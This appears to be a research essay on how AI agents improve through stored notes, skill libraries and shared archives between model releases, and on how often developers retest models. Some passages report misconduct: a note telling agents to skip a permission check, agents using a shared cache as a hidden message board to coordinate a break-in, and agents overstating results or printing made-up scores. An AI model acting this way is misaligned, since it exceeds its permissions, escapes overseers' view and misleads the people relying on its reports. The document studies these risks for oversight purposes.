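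Knowledge outside coverage may still receive another kind of feedback. The memory system in *Learning on the Job* learns from signals a business already has, such as whether a customer accepted a solution or an employee had to edit a draft. These signals can weed out notes that don't work, but they are much less likely to catch a note to skip a slow permission check, because the customer sees only that the job was finished quickly.

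*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) argues that learning after release removes the "last-mover advantage" that safety training now has. Safety training can correct habits from earlier stages of training when it comes last before release, but agents that learn from stored notes keep learning after that training ends. The post also warns that goals and values could spread from one agent to another through shared memory.

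### Counting growth instead of days

A developer can also decide when to test based on how much its models have changed, instead of how much time has passed. Anthropic used both methods, according to its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). It tested a model for dangerous capabilities once its training had used four times as much computing power as that of the last model tested, and it re-tested its most capable model every three months to account for improvements in fine-tuning. For models whose weights change in use, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes an automatic re-evaluation if they drift too far from the version that evaluators tested.

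Suppose a developer applied this idea to stores and took a snapshot every time accumulated capability doubled. If it doubled every ten days, T would fall to ten days. With D still at 30 days, capability could grow 16-fold before the next release, compared with 512-fold if the developer took a snapshot every 60 days. The trigger would shorten the wait for a snapshot but not the month of testing and retraining, during which capability would double three more times.

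To limit growth during that month, the developer would have to stop agents from adding to the store. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a similar measure, a gate that stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where evaluators can reliably predict its behaviour. They would ideally test the system after every step of learning, but consider this infeasible for systems that adapt often and differently for each user. In the model, a gate that closes after each doubling and opens when the corrected version arrives would limit the uncorrected gain to twofold. With a doubling time of 30 days and a D of 30, the agents would be unable to save anything half the time, which a business might not accept.

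Triggers and gates both require measuring what the store adds. The most direct method is to give the same model the same tasks twice, once with the store as it was at the last snapshot and once with the store as it is today. The difference in score is the uncorrected gain on those tasks. Goemans and colleagues call for similar research on the difference between a model alone and the same model with everything people have added to it. The agents must not save anything during the test, or the next test might partly measure how well they remember this one.

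## How much an agent gains from a store while its weights stay fixed

In 2026, several teams gave a model the same tasks with and without a store. The largest gains were between 10 and 17 percentage points, many were close to zero, and some stores made the agent worse.

### How a skill library improves itself

Most of these teams tested skill libraries, which are stores of short pieces of advice that an agent draws from its own earlier tasks. After each task, the agent learns whether it succeeded, and the model writes a new entry or revises an old one. The agent retrieves the entry when a similar task comes up. The system periodically deletes entries that don't seem to help.

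*HYPERSKILL* (Xu, Yang and Huang, 2026) describes a system in which the model splits each new task into a few steps. The system searches its library for earlier tasks with similar steps or a similar description, picks the skills that occur most often among them, and puts these into the context window. After the attempt, it compares the agent's answer with the correct one. The model then writes down one to three strategies worth repeating if the attempt succeeded, or mistakes to avoid if it failed. If a new skill is nearly identical to an old one, the system merges them.

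The system cleans up ten times in the course of a run. It deletes any entry that it has retrieved at least three times and that scores below 0.2 on this formula:

0.7 × success rate + 0.3 × speed

Speed ranges from 0 for the slowest attempts to 1 for those with the fewest steps. An entry with no successes and a speed of 0.5 scores 0.15, so the system deletes it. At the same speed, an entry with one success in five uses scores 0.29 and stays. An entry that has never led to a success can also stay if its attempts were short, since a speed of 0.8 gives it a score of 0.24.

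One entry, "Internal First Strategy", is advice to explore a website's own pages before searching elsewhere. The agent had learned this from at least six earlier tasks about institutions' websites. It later had to explain how late-game strategies differ between the Malians and the Chinese in the computer game *Age of Empires IV*. With the entry in its context window, the agent opened the game's official site and read the pages on the two civilisations. It then tried Reddit and YouTube, found the details on a fan wiki, and answered correctly after 11 steps.

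Xu and colleagues credit the entry with keeping the agent from searching elsewhere too soon, but the evidence for this is weak. The agent had already run a general web search by its second step, and it found the details on an outside site. The researchers had also instructed the model, in the prompt for these tasks, to always start from the site's main page, so the entry may have added very little. Comparing whole runs with and without the library is a better test.

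### Gains over the first thousand tasks

Xu and colleagues made that comparison with GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B on three sets of questions that require web searches and other tools. The agent worked through the questions one at a time, so a run took roughly the number of questions multiplied by the average time per question.

| Test | Model | Questions | Solved without memory | Solved with HyperSkill | Length of run |
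|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xBench | Qwen3 | 100 | 46 | 52 | 1 h 11 min |
| xBench | GPT-4o | 100 | 54 | 62 | 1 h 21 min |
| GAIA | Qwen3 | 165 | 53 | 61 | 1 h 32 min |
| GAIA | GPT-4o | 165 | 54 | 73 | 2 h 11 min |
| WebWalkerQA | Qwen3 | 170 | 67 | 86 | 1 h 29 min |
| WebWalkerQA | GPT-4o | 170 | 79 | 87 | 2 h 37 min |

The same system gives somewhat different answers each time, so a gain of eight questions could be partly luck, though a gain of 19 is harder to explain that way. On GAIA, GPT-4o solved 35% more questions with the library than without it, in little more than two hours. More than 700 runs of that length would have fit in the ten weeks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but the gain would be 700 times as large only if the agent kept improving at the same rate.

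Xu and colleagues plotted the share of questions that Qwen3 had solved so far against the number it had attempted. On GAIA, HyperSkill's line climbs steadily from the early questions to the last. The line understates the improvement because each point averages over all the questions attempted so far. If an agent solves 24 of its first 80 questions and 40 of the next 80, the line rises only from 30% to 40%, although the agent solved 50% of the second 80.

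Every system had the same questions in the same order, and only HyperSkill's line kept rising, which suggests that the rise didn't come from easier questions towards the end. Other systems peaked early. One of them, DiLu, did well at the start of xBench, stalled or slipped in the middle, then recovered to finish level with HyperSkill at 52%. With Qwen3, seven of the ten rival memory systems did worse on xBench than the same model with no memory.

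HyperSkill's longest run stopped after 170 questions, and its gains might have levelled off soon afterwards. *HOMER* (Ji, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer run, in which an agent answered 1,276 questions about videos that averaged 35 minutes. The system updated its skills after every batch of 64 questions, for 20 batches in total. A pattern had to recur at least eight times before it became a skill, and the system switched off skills whose success rate fell below its running average.

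Ji and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without these updates, giving both versions the same stored record of the videos. Accuracy was 27.4% without the updates and 30.6% with them, a difference of about 41 correct answers. The gap widened in the second half of the run, so there was no sign of a plateau by the end.

The gain came from only 14 skills. The agent used a skill for questions about the people in a video 100 times and answered 42% of those questions correctly. That is higher than the system's overall accuracy of 30.6%, but slightly lower than its 44% on all questions about people. A skill for questions that combine sound and pictures is better evidence that skills help, with 39% correct against 31% for all such questions. The system switched off every skill for general knowledge questions because of poor results.

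A library's gain also depends on what it contained at the start. In *Skill-V*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a model while its library developed, then fixed the weights and changed only the library. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the model succeeded in 78.6% of cases with no library, 89.0% with the starting library, and 95.3% with the final one. The system's additions and revisions therefore raised success by 6.3 points, less than the 10.4 points from the starting library. Both gains may be smaller for an ordinary model, because this one had trained with a library in its context window and may have come to depend on it.

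### Familiar tasks and new ones

Two other teams froze the library after a short learning period and then tested it on new tasks, which shows more clearly whether the agent learned something general.

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 180 tasks in 30 families of six, covering work such as fixing code and arranging meetings. The agent learns from the first three tasks in a family. The researchers then freeze the library and give the agent three harder tasks. One makes the familiar problem part of a larger request, another offers a tempting shortcut that leads to a wrong result, and the last requires several skills at once. The learning period is therefore very short, with at most three updates per family.

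Across ten models, a library that agents wrote themselves made almost no difference on the harder tasks. When the system updated the library after every learning task, the average success rate was 0.4 percentage points higher than with no library. When the system wrote an entry after the first task and revised it only after failures, the average was 2.6 points lower than with no library. Each model faced 90 harder tasks, so the first method added less than one success per model on average, and the second lost about two.

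Frequent updates can also reduce gains. Lei and colleagues had the models repeat the original learning tasks with the finished library. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.3 points higher with the library than without one when the system had revised entries only after failures, but only 1.1 points higher when it had updated them every time. They explain that more updates make a library cover more situations but also fill it with details relevant to only one task.

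Agents did best on the harder tasks when they had only shortened records of their earlier attempts and no written skills. They succeeded in 37.6% of cases, compared with an average of 34.7% without any store. The records evidently contained useful details that the models left out when turning the records into general advice.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tracks an agent's progress from one update of its store to the next. The agents trade in simulated markets based partly on real cryptocurrency data. Each run has five learning episodes, and in each one the agent makes three trading decisions and can then update its store. The researchers kept the weights fixed and copied the store before the first episode and after each update. They then tested all six copies on episodes that the agents never learned from.

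The best method, SkillBoost, scored 1.60 points higher than an agent without a store on episodes similar to those it had learned from. Its lead fell to 0.54 when the market data had a different form or the other traders behaved differently. Switching off the store during testing lowered SkillBoost's score by 1.24 points, so the gain depended on what it had saved. Another method, SkillOpt, scored 0.76 points higher than the agent without a store on similar episodes but 0.27 lower on the changed ones.

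Lin and colleagues also checked whether agents lost an ability after three updates about unrelated kinds of market. Scores fell in 11% to 24% of runs, depending on the method. Much of this was chance, because scores also fell in 24% of runs without a store. But when scores fell, they fell further with SkillOpt, by an average of 5.6 points compared with 3.1 without a store. Testing only the final average would miss the few runs in which an agent had become much worse.

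In a third kind of run, the researchers reversed a market pattern after the agent had learned it. No method reliably replaced the old rule, even after two episodes that contradicted it.

### Why gains level off

A larger library helps only if the agent can find the right entry. With GPT-4o, HyperSkill did best when it retrieved two entries at a time, and its results got worse as the number rose. When Xu and colleagues replaced HyperSkill's search method with a simple comparison of wording, Qwen3 solved 41% of the questions on xBench, compared with 46% with no memory.

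Two tasks can use the same words and still need different advice, so in Ma and colleagues' system a second model checks whether each retrieved skill applies to the task. It confidently rejected 29.6% of the retrieved skills. The full system succeeded in 95.3% of household tasks, compared with 71.9% for a version that relied on similar wording alone.

Clutter makes this worse because every new entry competes for the same few places in the context window. Lei and colleagues required agents to add or update a supporting file, such as a script or a reference table, at every revision. Gemini 3 Flash built one of the largest libraries, and its success rate on the harder tasks fell to 27.8%, from 35.6% with no library. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, a system that added skills without revising old ones succeeded in 68.8% of tasks, compared with 73.4% for one with a fixed library. The weights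 were still being trained in that experiment, so the library may not explain the whole difference.

Some entries are too narrow to reuse. Xu and colleagues told their model to avoid titles like "Search for Zip Codes" and to prefer ones like "Targeted Database Search". But general advice adds little, because it probably appeared many times in the model's pretraining data. The web shop's note about the clocks is useless at another company, and replacing it with a reminder to check time zones would add nothing new. The most valuable entries fall between these extremes, and an agent may soon have written most of those that a particular job offers.

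The agent also has to know whether it succeeded. In HyperSkill's main runs, the system saw the correct answer after every question, which an agent at work often can't. Xu and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o judge its own attempts. The library's contribution then fell from 11.5 points to 6.1 on GAIA, and from 4.7 to 0.9 on WebWalkerQA. They describe the loss as modest because the system kept at least 88% of its total score, but most of that score came from the model and not the library.

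Lin and colleagues found a similar problem when a system chooses between updates. Letting the model propose four versions of an update instead of one produced better candidates, but the system often failed to pick them, and its results on changed markets got worse. The system's own check of an update matched a later test on new episodes only about 56% of the time. A stricter rule for accepting updates cut the share of harmful ones from 12.4% to 6.2%, but it made the system miss a better version in 16.5% of cases.

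A stronger model might write better entries and judge its work more accurately, so none of these problems is a permanent limit. But no run described here shows the steady doubling that would make the uncorrected gain grow fastest. The longest run covers 1,276 questions, too few to tell whether its gains would have continued or slowly levelled off.

### Whether notes could hold a new science

Byrnes thinks fixed weights impose a limit that no improvement to a library would remove. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes a passage in which he says he believes language models can't do "open-ended continual learning" at all. By this he means inventing new fields of knowledge, then further fields that build on those, without outside help, as humanity has done since about 30,000 BC. If he is wrong, he expects language models to need continual changes to their weights,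 because the context window alone would not be enough.

Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in the discussion below his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. Developers remove every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training data. After training the model, they put several textbooks on the subject into its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the books, or develop the subject further.

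His reason is that the concepts depend on each other. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding how a matrix multiplies a vector. A model passes its text through a fixed number of layers before it produces each word or piece of a word, and Byrnes thinks these are too few steps to build up the whole subject from nothing. A student with the same books needs weeks, but her brain changes as she studies, so she may later understand a sentence that made no sense to her at first. The model's weights don't change, so on this argument it can't understand the notes it writes for itself any more than it can understand the textbooks.

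One commenter replied that a model can reason over any number of passes through its layers, because each word it writes becomes part of its input. Training could also teach it to write explanations that suit the way it reads, and to try another when one fails. Byrnes answered that the model would still have to make sense of each explanation in a single pass. The commenter added that AI research may not need learning this deep, because models already learn the relevant mathematics and programming in pretraining.

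The experiments with skill libraries show that a model with fixed weights can improve through its context window, which Byrnes doesn't deny. They don't test his stronger claim, because no task required a concept missing from pretraining and no run was long enough for a series of discoveries to build on one another. Skills such as "Cross-Source Validation", another HyperSkill entry, combine ideas the model already had. The reversed market patterns come closest to a test, since the agents had to give up a rule they had learned. But their failure to do so is only weak evidence for Byrnes, because the idea that a trend can reverse is hardly new to a language model and two episodes are little to learn from.

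The linear algebra experiment would be a much better test, but Byrnes writes that nobody has run it, so the limit remains a conjecture. It also may not matter for most jobs. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that stored text may be enough for most learning at work, while the hardest research, for example on cancer, might require changes to the weights. If so, the web shop's agents could keep improving for months without reaching Byrnes's limit. If Byrnes is right, though, a gap as wide as the one between human culture and genes would require weights that change during use as well as a store.

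## How fast groups of agents build on one another's findings

The web shop's agents share a folder, so each can start from what the others have learned. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams let groups of AI agents work on a problem together and recorded their progress. Most groups did better than agents working alone, but eight agents were much less than eight times as fast as one.

### Three ingredients of progress

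In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes objects that Pope's account of human culture covers how people generate and share ideas but leaves out selection and accumulation, which progress also requires. Byrnes accepts that language models can pass on ideas, but argues that a group that only generates and shares ideas will also share its mistakes, such as misleading AI-generated pictures in search results. In a healthy science, somebody removes the mistakes from the next edition of the textbook, and new students start from the improved version.

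Agents that share a store of ideas still need a way to select the good ones. People select ideas by testing them or by judging whether they make sense and fit what is already known, and most research involves both. Nearly all the agents in the experiments below had an automatic score that showed within minutes or hours whether an idea had worked, so selection was unusually easy for them.

### Sharing compared with isolation

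In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) gave AI agents an archive for their own research papers. The agents worked in teams called "laboratories", each of which read earlier work, planned an experiment, ran it and wrote it up. The task was to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 test, without changing any model's weights. For each paper they wrote, the agents read five papers from a public archive and five from their own.

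One laboratory of AI agents wrote 40 papers in 51 hours, at a cost of $92, and raised its best score from 70.2% to 78.2%. When the agents could not read their earlier papers, their scores levelled off at 73.4% and 73.8%, with little improvement after the tenth paper. Both versions followed the same procedure, so more than half of the gain depended on access to the earlier papers.

Some of the gain is luck, because the best of 40 attempts on the same 500 problems will look better than it really is. But three more runs with the archive averaged 77.4%. The winning method, which has the model solve a problem in several ways and combine the answers according to its confidence in each, also helped on other tests. It raised GPT-4o mini's score on medical exam questions from 74.9% to 81.6%. Schmidgall and Moor describe the better discoveries as mostly variations on known techniques.

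Three laboratories then worked at the same time and read each other's papers. Their best score was 79.8%, only eight more problems than the single laboratory had solved, and the run produced three times as many papers and cost $280. The three laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, whereas the single one needed 23. If that means seven papers each, they had written 21 in total, so working in parallel saved time but hardly any work.

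*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compares agents that share their work with agents that can't see each other's. The agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, try to improve a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. The score, called validation loss, is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Three of the nine agents study the results and propose experiments, and the other six run them. All nine can read the best program so far, a log of every experiment, a list of dead ends and a discussion forum.

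The group lowered the loss from 0.998 to 0.9777 in 50 experiments. Six isolated agents ran 50 experiments in total and reached only 0.9833, achieving about 72% of the group's improvement. However, a single agent that ran all 50 experiments reached 0.9790. The isolated agents probably did worse because each could build on only about eight experiments. The group's advantage over them therefore reflects the value of accumulating results more than the value of having many agents.

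The group's lead over the single agent was 0.0013, within the range that Gao and colleagues attribute to chance. Three full runs by the group ended between 0.9777 and 0.9795, and the single agent got down to 0.9773 when it continued for 83 experiments.

Two other results favour the group more clearly. In the first, the group and the single agent both started from the program that had scored 0.9777, with the same list of dead ends. The group accepted seven changes in 93 experiments and lowered the score to 0.9730, although one of the seven was only a new measurement of the starting program. The single agent found no improvement in 100 experiments. In the second, the agents improved a program that predicts how well mutated versions of the coronavirus spike protein bind to human cells. The group raised the correlation between predicted and measured rankings from 0.747 to an average of 0.838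 over three runs, compared with 0.809 for the single agent, and the group's worst run beat the single agent's best.

The group and the single agent had the same computing power for experiments, but the group used more tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A single agent that used as many tokens might have narrowed the gap a little.

Access to a shared store was not enough by itself. In one version of the language model task, the researchers divided the agents into fixed teams at the start. The agents could still read and comment on everything, but they scored 0.9833, no better than the isolated agents. When the researchers instead used fixed copies of the teams that the full system had formed, the score was 0.9794. These are single runs, but the differences from the full system are larger than chance would usually produce. Gao and colleagues attribute the differences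 to the freedom of agents in the full system to regroup when a line of research stopped producing results.

### A twelve-day run and a fleet of robots

*Agora* (Zhang, Zou et al., 2026) ran 13 agents for nearly 12 days. Their task was to fill in the weights of a small language model using 141 existing models, none of which had matching dimensions, and no training data. The agents chose their own experiments and published 1,703 contributions to a shared archive, including failures, hypotheses and checks of each other's results. They reached 1.899 bits per byte, compared with 3.39 for random weights and about 1.0 for a normally trained model of similar size.

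The agents often built on each other's work. The best solution descends from 144 earlier contributions, and 115 of the 144 links in that ancestry connect two different accounts. But progress soon slowed. The first 18 scored results, which the agents published in about 13 hours, produced about 98% of the improvement, and the other 1,106 produced the rest. Eight of the 13 agents did not start until the next day. A snapshot at the end of the first day would have captured nearly all of the gain, although the remainder may have been much harder to find.

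Zhang and colleagues also helped the agents. After several days, more than a third of the agents' activity focused on one cluster of similar ideas. The researchers then added a display of neglected ideas and told eight agents to look at it first. Less than three hours after those agents restarted, one of them set a new record using a part of the model that the others had mostly ignored. The researchers did not run isolated agents on the same problem, and they note that only a matched comparison could show whether sharing made discovery more efficient.

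In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave each of eight two-armed robots its own agent. The agents wrote control programs, tried them on the robots, and copied or merged each other's successful ideas through a shared code archive. One robot and its agent took about five hours to master pushing a T-shaped block into position, while eight pairs took about two hours. In another task, putting pins into holes four millimetres wide, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

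Eight robots finished the work between two and three times as fast as one. Together they spent about 16 robot-hours on the block, compared with five for the single robot. Sharing may not explain all of the time saved. Eight agents that never communicated would probably also finish sooner than one, because the luckiest of them would succeed early. Xiao and colleagues did not test this.

| Experiment | Group | Result | Compared with | Equal budgets? |
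|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidgall and Moor, own earlier papers | 1 laboratory, 51 hours, $92 | 78.2% (from 70.2%) | 73.4% and 73.8% without earlier papers | Same procedure |
| Schmidgall and Moor, shared papers | 3 laboratories, 42 to 64 hours, $280 | 79.8% (from 70.2%) | 78.2% for one laboratory | No, three times the papers and cost |
| Gao and colleagues, language model | 9 agents, 50 five-minute experiments | 0.9777 (from 0.998) | 0.9833 for six isolated agents, 0.9790 for one agent | Same experiments, but more tokens for the group |
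| Gao and colleagues, spike protein | 9 agents | 0.838 (from 0.747) | 0.809 for one agent | Same experiments, but tokens not matched |
| Zhang and colleagues | 13 agents, nearly 12 days | 1.899 (from 3.39) | No comparison | No comparison |
| Xiao and colleagues, T-shaped block | 8 robots, about 2 hours | Task mastered | About 5 hours for one robot | No, 16 robot-hours against 5 |

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a population of about ten thousand agents, most of them in teams under a few hundred lead researchers. The lead researchers, also agents, write proposals, and a panel of AI judges decides which proposals get computing time. A human sets the budget and the general topic. When the topic was how to pretrain language models better, one laboratory in the population reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing power by growing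 a large model out of a smaller trained one. Other laboratories tested the idea and don't all agree. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared the population with unorganised agents on the same budget.

Agents can also form groups that nobody planned. According to Asaria and colleagues, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests turned a shared software cache into a message board in July 2026 and used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days, some agents were assigning tasks to others. A developer who read only the stores meant for agents would have missed the message board.

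### Why speed lags behind numbers

Agents in a group often duplicate one another's work. Five of the six isolated agents in the language model task discovered the same first improvement, halving the amount of text processed in each training step. Gao and colleagues estimate that these duplicates made up about a third of the experiments. A shared log would have prevented most of them, but it can't help when several agents have the same idea before any has published it. Schmidgall and Moor's three laboratories sometimes ran overlapping experiments for this reason.

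Copies of one model are especially likely to think alike. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which about 95% of the 4,000 research ideas a language model generated were duplicates. Sharing can make this worse by drawing agents towards the current leader. In the twelve-day run, different accounts posted identical scores 523 times, within an hour of each other in 76% of cases. These matches show many agents crowding around the same few results, but they don't prove that two agents had the same idea, because some came from agents re-running or checking the same program.

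Agents also need time to read one another's notes. If every agent reads everything the others write, two agents have two sets of notes to read between them, four have 12, and eight have 56. Xiao and colleagues found that agents in larger fleets spent more of their time summarising each other's work, while their robots stood idle for longer. The number of tokens used per minute rose roughly in line with the number of robots up to four, then jumped at eight.

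Because of these drawbacks, a larger group can do worse than a smaller one with the same number of experiments. In the language model task, groups of two, four and nine agents all ended at about 0.978, while a group of 14 reached only 0.9821 (lower is better). When agents had to start the spike protein task from scratch, two agents reached a correlation of 0.874, nine reached 0.670 and 14 reached 0.506. But groups of nine did best at predicting whether a drug blocks a channel that the heart needs. Gao and colleagues recommend starting with a small group and adding agents only while results improve.

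Adding agents also can't make a single experiment run faster. When Gao and colleagues let the same nine agents use more graphics processors at once, the average time per experiment fell from 9.7 minutes with one processor to 6.4 with two and 4.4 with four. Judging by these times, about three minutes of each experiment, mostly the agents' own thinking, did not shrink. Even unlimited processors would therefore make the group only three or four times as fast, unless the agents did their thinking while other experiments were running.

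### The square root of the group

Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, work out how the need to keep up with others slows a group. In their model, each of N researchers has a whole-number level of knowledge and acts once per unit of time on average. Each action is either an innovation, which raises the researcher's own level by one, or an assimilation, which copies the level of somebody who knows more.

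In the best case, all the researchers know who is ahead. Those at the highest level innovate and the others catch up. Suppose one researcher has just reached a new level. The chance that she is also the next to act, and so moves the frontier again, is 1/N. If somebody else acts first, that person catches up, and the chance that the following action moves the frontier is 2/N, then 3/N, and so on. The probability that the first n actions all fail to move it is

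(1 − 1/N) × (1 − 2/N) × … × (1 − n/N) ≈ e^(−n²/2N)

Adding up these probabilities for every n from zero gives the average number of actions needed, which is about √(πN/2) in a large group. The group performs N actions per unit of time, so the frontier advances at a speed of about

√(2N/π)

A group therefore has to be four times as large to advance twice as fast. This approximation is good for large groups, and for small ones we can add up the exact probabilities. Eight researchers advance about 2.5 times as fast as one, 100 about eight times as fast and 10,000 about 80 times as fast. In the group of 100, only about 8% of actions are innovations, and the rest are catching up. The speed-up for eight researchers matches that of the robots that pushed the T-shaped block, but this may be a coincidence, since luck alone could have saved the robots some time.

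In the worst case, the researchers don't know how much anybody knows, including themselves. Each action is an innovation with probability q. Otherwise the researcher consults a randomly chosen colleague and learns something only if the colleague knows more. Nunn and colleagues show that the group's speed then has a ceiling, however large the group is. Under their formula, the ceiling is highest when q is about 0.72, at about 1.44 times the speed of one researcher who only innovates. Two researchers do best if they innovate about 95% of the time. Members of larger groups should therefore spend more time learning from others, even though they gain much less from it than in the best case.

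The two cases differ only in how easily a researcher can find the person who knows most. A store that shows the best result so far, like Gao and colleagues', is close to the best case. A folder with thousands of unsorted notes is closer to the worst, and adding more agents would achieve little. In that situation, better search tools could speed up a group more than doubling its size would.

The model leaves out some things that could make real groups faster. It puts all knowledge on a single ladder, so two researchers can't combine different discoveries, whereas the agents in the language model task combined changes to the language model's size, its training schedule and the method that adjusts its weights. It also makes reading a result take as long as discovering it, whereas an agent can read in seconds about an experiment that took five minutes or more. But the model also leaves out false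 findings, which would slow a group down.

### Where checking is cheap and where it isn't

False findings are less of a problem where a computer can check every answer. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, which worked because the rules settle who has won. In mathematics, a program called Lean can check that each step of a formal proof follows from the last. Nothing comparable exists for law, economics, military strategy or running a business. Byrnes thinks a cynic who said that even people have made no progress in these fields for 50 years would be partly right but greatly exaggerating.

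In 2025, Byrnes knew of no long-standing mathematical conjecture that AI had proved by itself. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025.

These results do not measure how fast agents accumulate knowledge, because they came from a succession of retrained models, and often from people working with those models. Anthropic alone released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 during those six months. Some of the progress therefore came from changes to the weights, which developers could test before each release. To measure accumulation among agents alone, we would have to compare how many problems one model with fixed weights solves with and without a store of its own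 earlier proofs.

AI research lies in between. A training run gives a clear score, but a full-sized one is slow and expensive. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Its *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The models' reports overstated what they had found. If the models had been writing for a shared archive, other agents would have started from those reports.

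Schmidgall and Moor saw the same danger even on a test with known answers. When an experiment crashed, their system sometimes deleted the important part of the program to remove the error and printed a made-up score, which then appeared in a paper. The researchers checked the code and output behind each score by hand before publishing it. Agents in other laboratories don't wait for such checks, because they can read a paper as soon as it reaches the archive.

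In Gao and colleagues' system, every agent starts from the best program so far, so one false improvement would mislead them all. If an improvement is small enough to be chance, an agent runs the program again with different random numbers, and the group adopts it only if both runs beat the old program. In the twelve-day run, agents published 165 checks of each other's results and reported no failures. But those checks repeated the same test on the same 200 texts, so they could confirm that a score was genuine but couldn't show whether the method would work as well on other texts.

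Selecting good findings is harder when nobody knows the right answer. Xie (2026), in *Forage V2*, studies jobs such as collecting every article from an archive, where the agent doesn't know how many articles there are. In an earlier experiment, an agent that judged its own work reported that it had found everything when it had found 15.9%. Xie then had one agent collect items and another estimate the total, and prevented each from seeing the other's code. With this arrangement, the agents found 98.8%.

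In the newer experiments, the agents also write down lessons after each run. Over six runs, Claude Opus wrote 54 notes on how to compile a list of NVIDIA's desktop graphics cards. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, covered an average of 93.1% of the cards without these notes and 98.6% with them, at about half the cost. Three of the runs with notes also reached the same total, 266 cards, which Xie takes as a sign that the notes improve the estimate. But all three had read the same notes, so they would also have agreed if the notes were wrong.

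## How often developers retrain and re-evaluate models

A model's weights usually stay the same for several times as long as the longest timed experiment with groups of agents, which ran for nearly twelve days. Between February 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic released a new flagship model about every seven weeks, and customers who stayed with one line of its models waited about ten weeks for each successor.

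### Two years of releases

The table lists the main models that Anthropic and OpenAI released for general use. It leaves out smaller models, except for two Sonnet models that scored higher than every earlier Claude model on a standard programming test. Most of the Anthropic dates come from systems-analysis.ru's reference page *Anthropic's large language models*, and the Opus 5 date comes from the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The other dates come from the companies' announcements, such as Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

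| Model | Release date | Days since the developer's previous flagship |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
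| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 48 |
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |

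Anthropic's average gap between model releases fell from 69 days over the first six intervals to about 35 over the last six, partly because the company began selling two lines side by side, Opus and the more expensive Fable. Within the Opus line alone, the gap averaged 82 days up to Opus 4.7 and 53 days after it.

The gaps between OpenAI's model releases averaged 72 days in 2025. By November 2026, the company had released at least five more numbered models, most recently GPT-6.2 Astra, so its average gap in 2026 was about 70 days or less.

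A new release corrects only the agents whose owners switch to it, and many owners delay switching. Willison cites July 2026 billing data from Ramp, which provides payment cards to 70,000 businesses. These businesses spent about four times as much on Opus 4.6 as on Opus 4.7, which had been available since April. They also spent more than twice as much on Sonnet 4.6 as on Sonnet 5, though Sonnet 5 had been out for only a month. A business that stayed with Opus 4.6 until Opus 5 came out would have run its agents on the same weights for 169 days.

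### New bases and old ones

For a new release, a developer may train a model from scratch or train an existing one further. The difference matters because post-training, which includes alignment training, is much easier to repeat than pretraining.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, meaning the model produced by pretraining alone, predicts unseen text. Two releases with the same loss probably share a base model, although separate pretraining runs could also reach the same loss.

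Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's model losses since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, according to a Chinese news report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Over those eight months, their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.5, so all of the improvement seems to have come from post-training.

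Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to selected customers in April 2026, and Fable 5, which followed in June, both had a loss of 0.250. Fable 5.1 had a slightly lower loss of 0.248. Its knowledge runs to June 2026, the month Fable 5 came out, so Anthropic must have trained it on some newer text. The loss then fell to 0.243 for Opus 5.5 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2.

Developers can also continue pretraining an existing base model on more text, a middle option between training a new base and reusing an old one. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 was made this way and that Opus 5.5 benefited from newer pretraining methods. Anthropic has published nothing that confirms or rules out either guess.

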